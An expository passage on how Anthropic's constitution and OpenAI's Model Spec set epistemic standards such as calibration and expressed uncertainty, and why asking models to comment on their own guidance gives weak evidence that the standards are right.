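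Developers already include some epistemic standards in the guidance they publish for their models. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when the evidence and sound reasoning point away from the position of an official scientific body. Anthropic also tells Claude to examine convenient conclusions at least as critically as inconvenient ones. In its Model Spec, first published in 2024, OpenAI likewise tells models to express uncertainty where it matters to the user.

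These aims do not specify a prior, a significance level or a list of permitted hypotheses, so training and the model's own judgment have to supply these details. Two models could follow the same instruction to be calibrated and still disagree about how much evidence a claim needs.

OpenAI and Anthropic both revise the guidance they write for their models, although the models can't change the documents themselves. OpenAI has published several dated versions of the Model Spec. Anthropic describes its constitution as unfinished, expects parts to look mistaken in retrospect, and has asked Claude models for comments on it. Asking the models is a sensible way to find unclear or inconsistent passages. But training on one version of the guidance may make a model's comments more favorable to it, so favorable comments are weak evidence that the standards are right.
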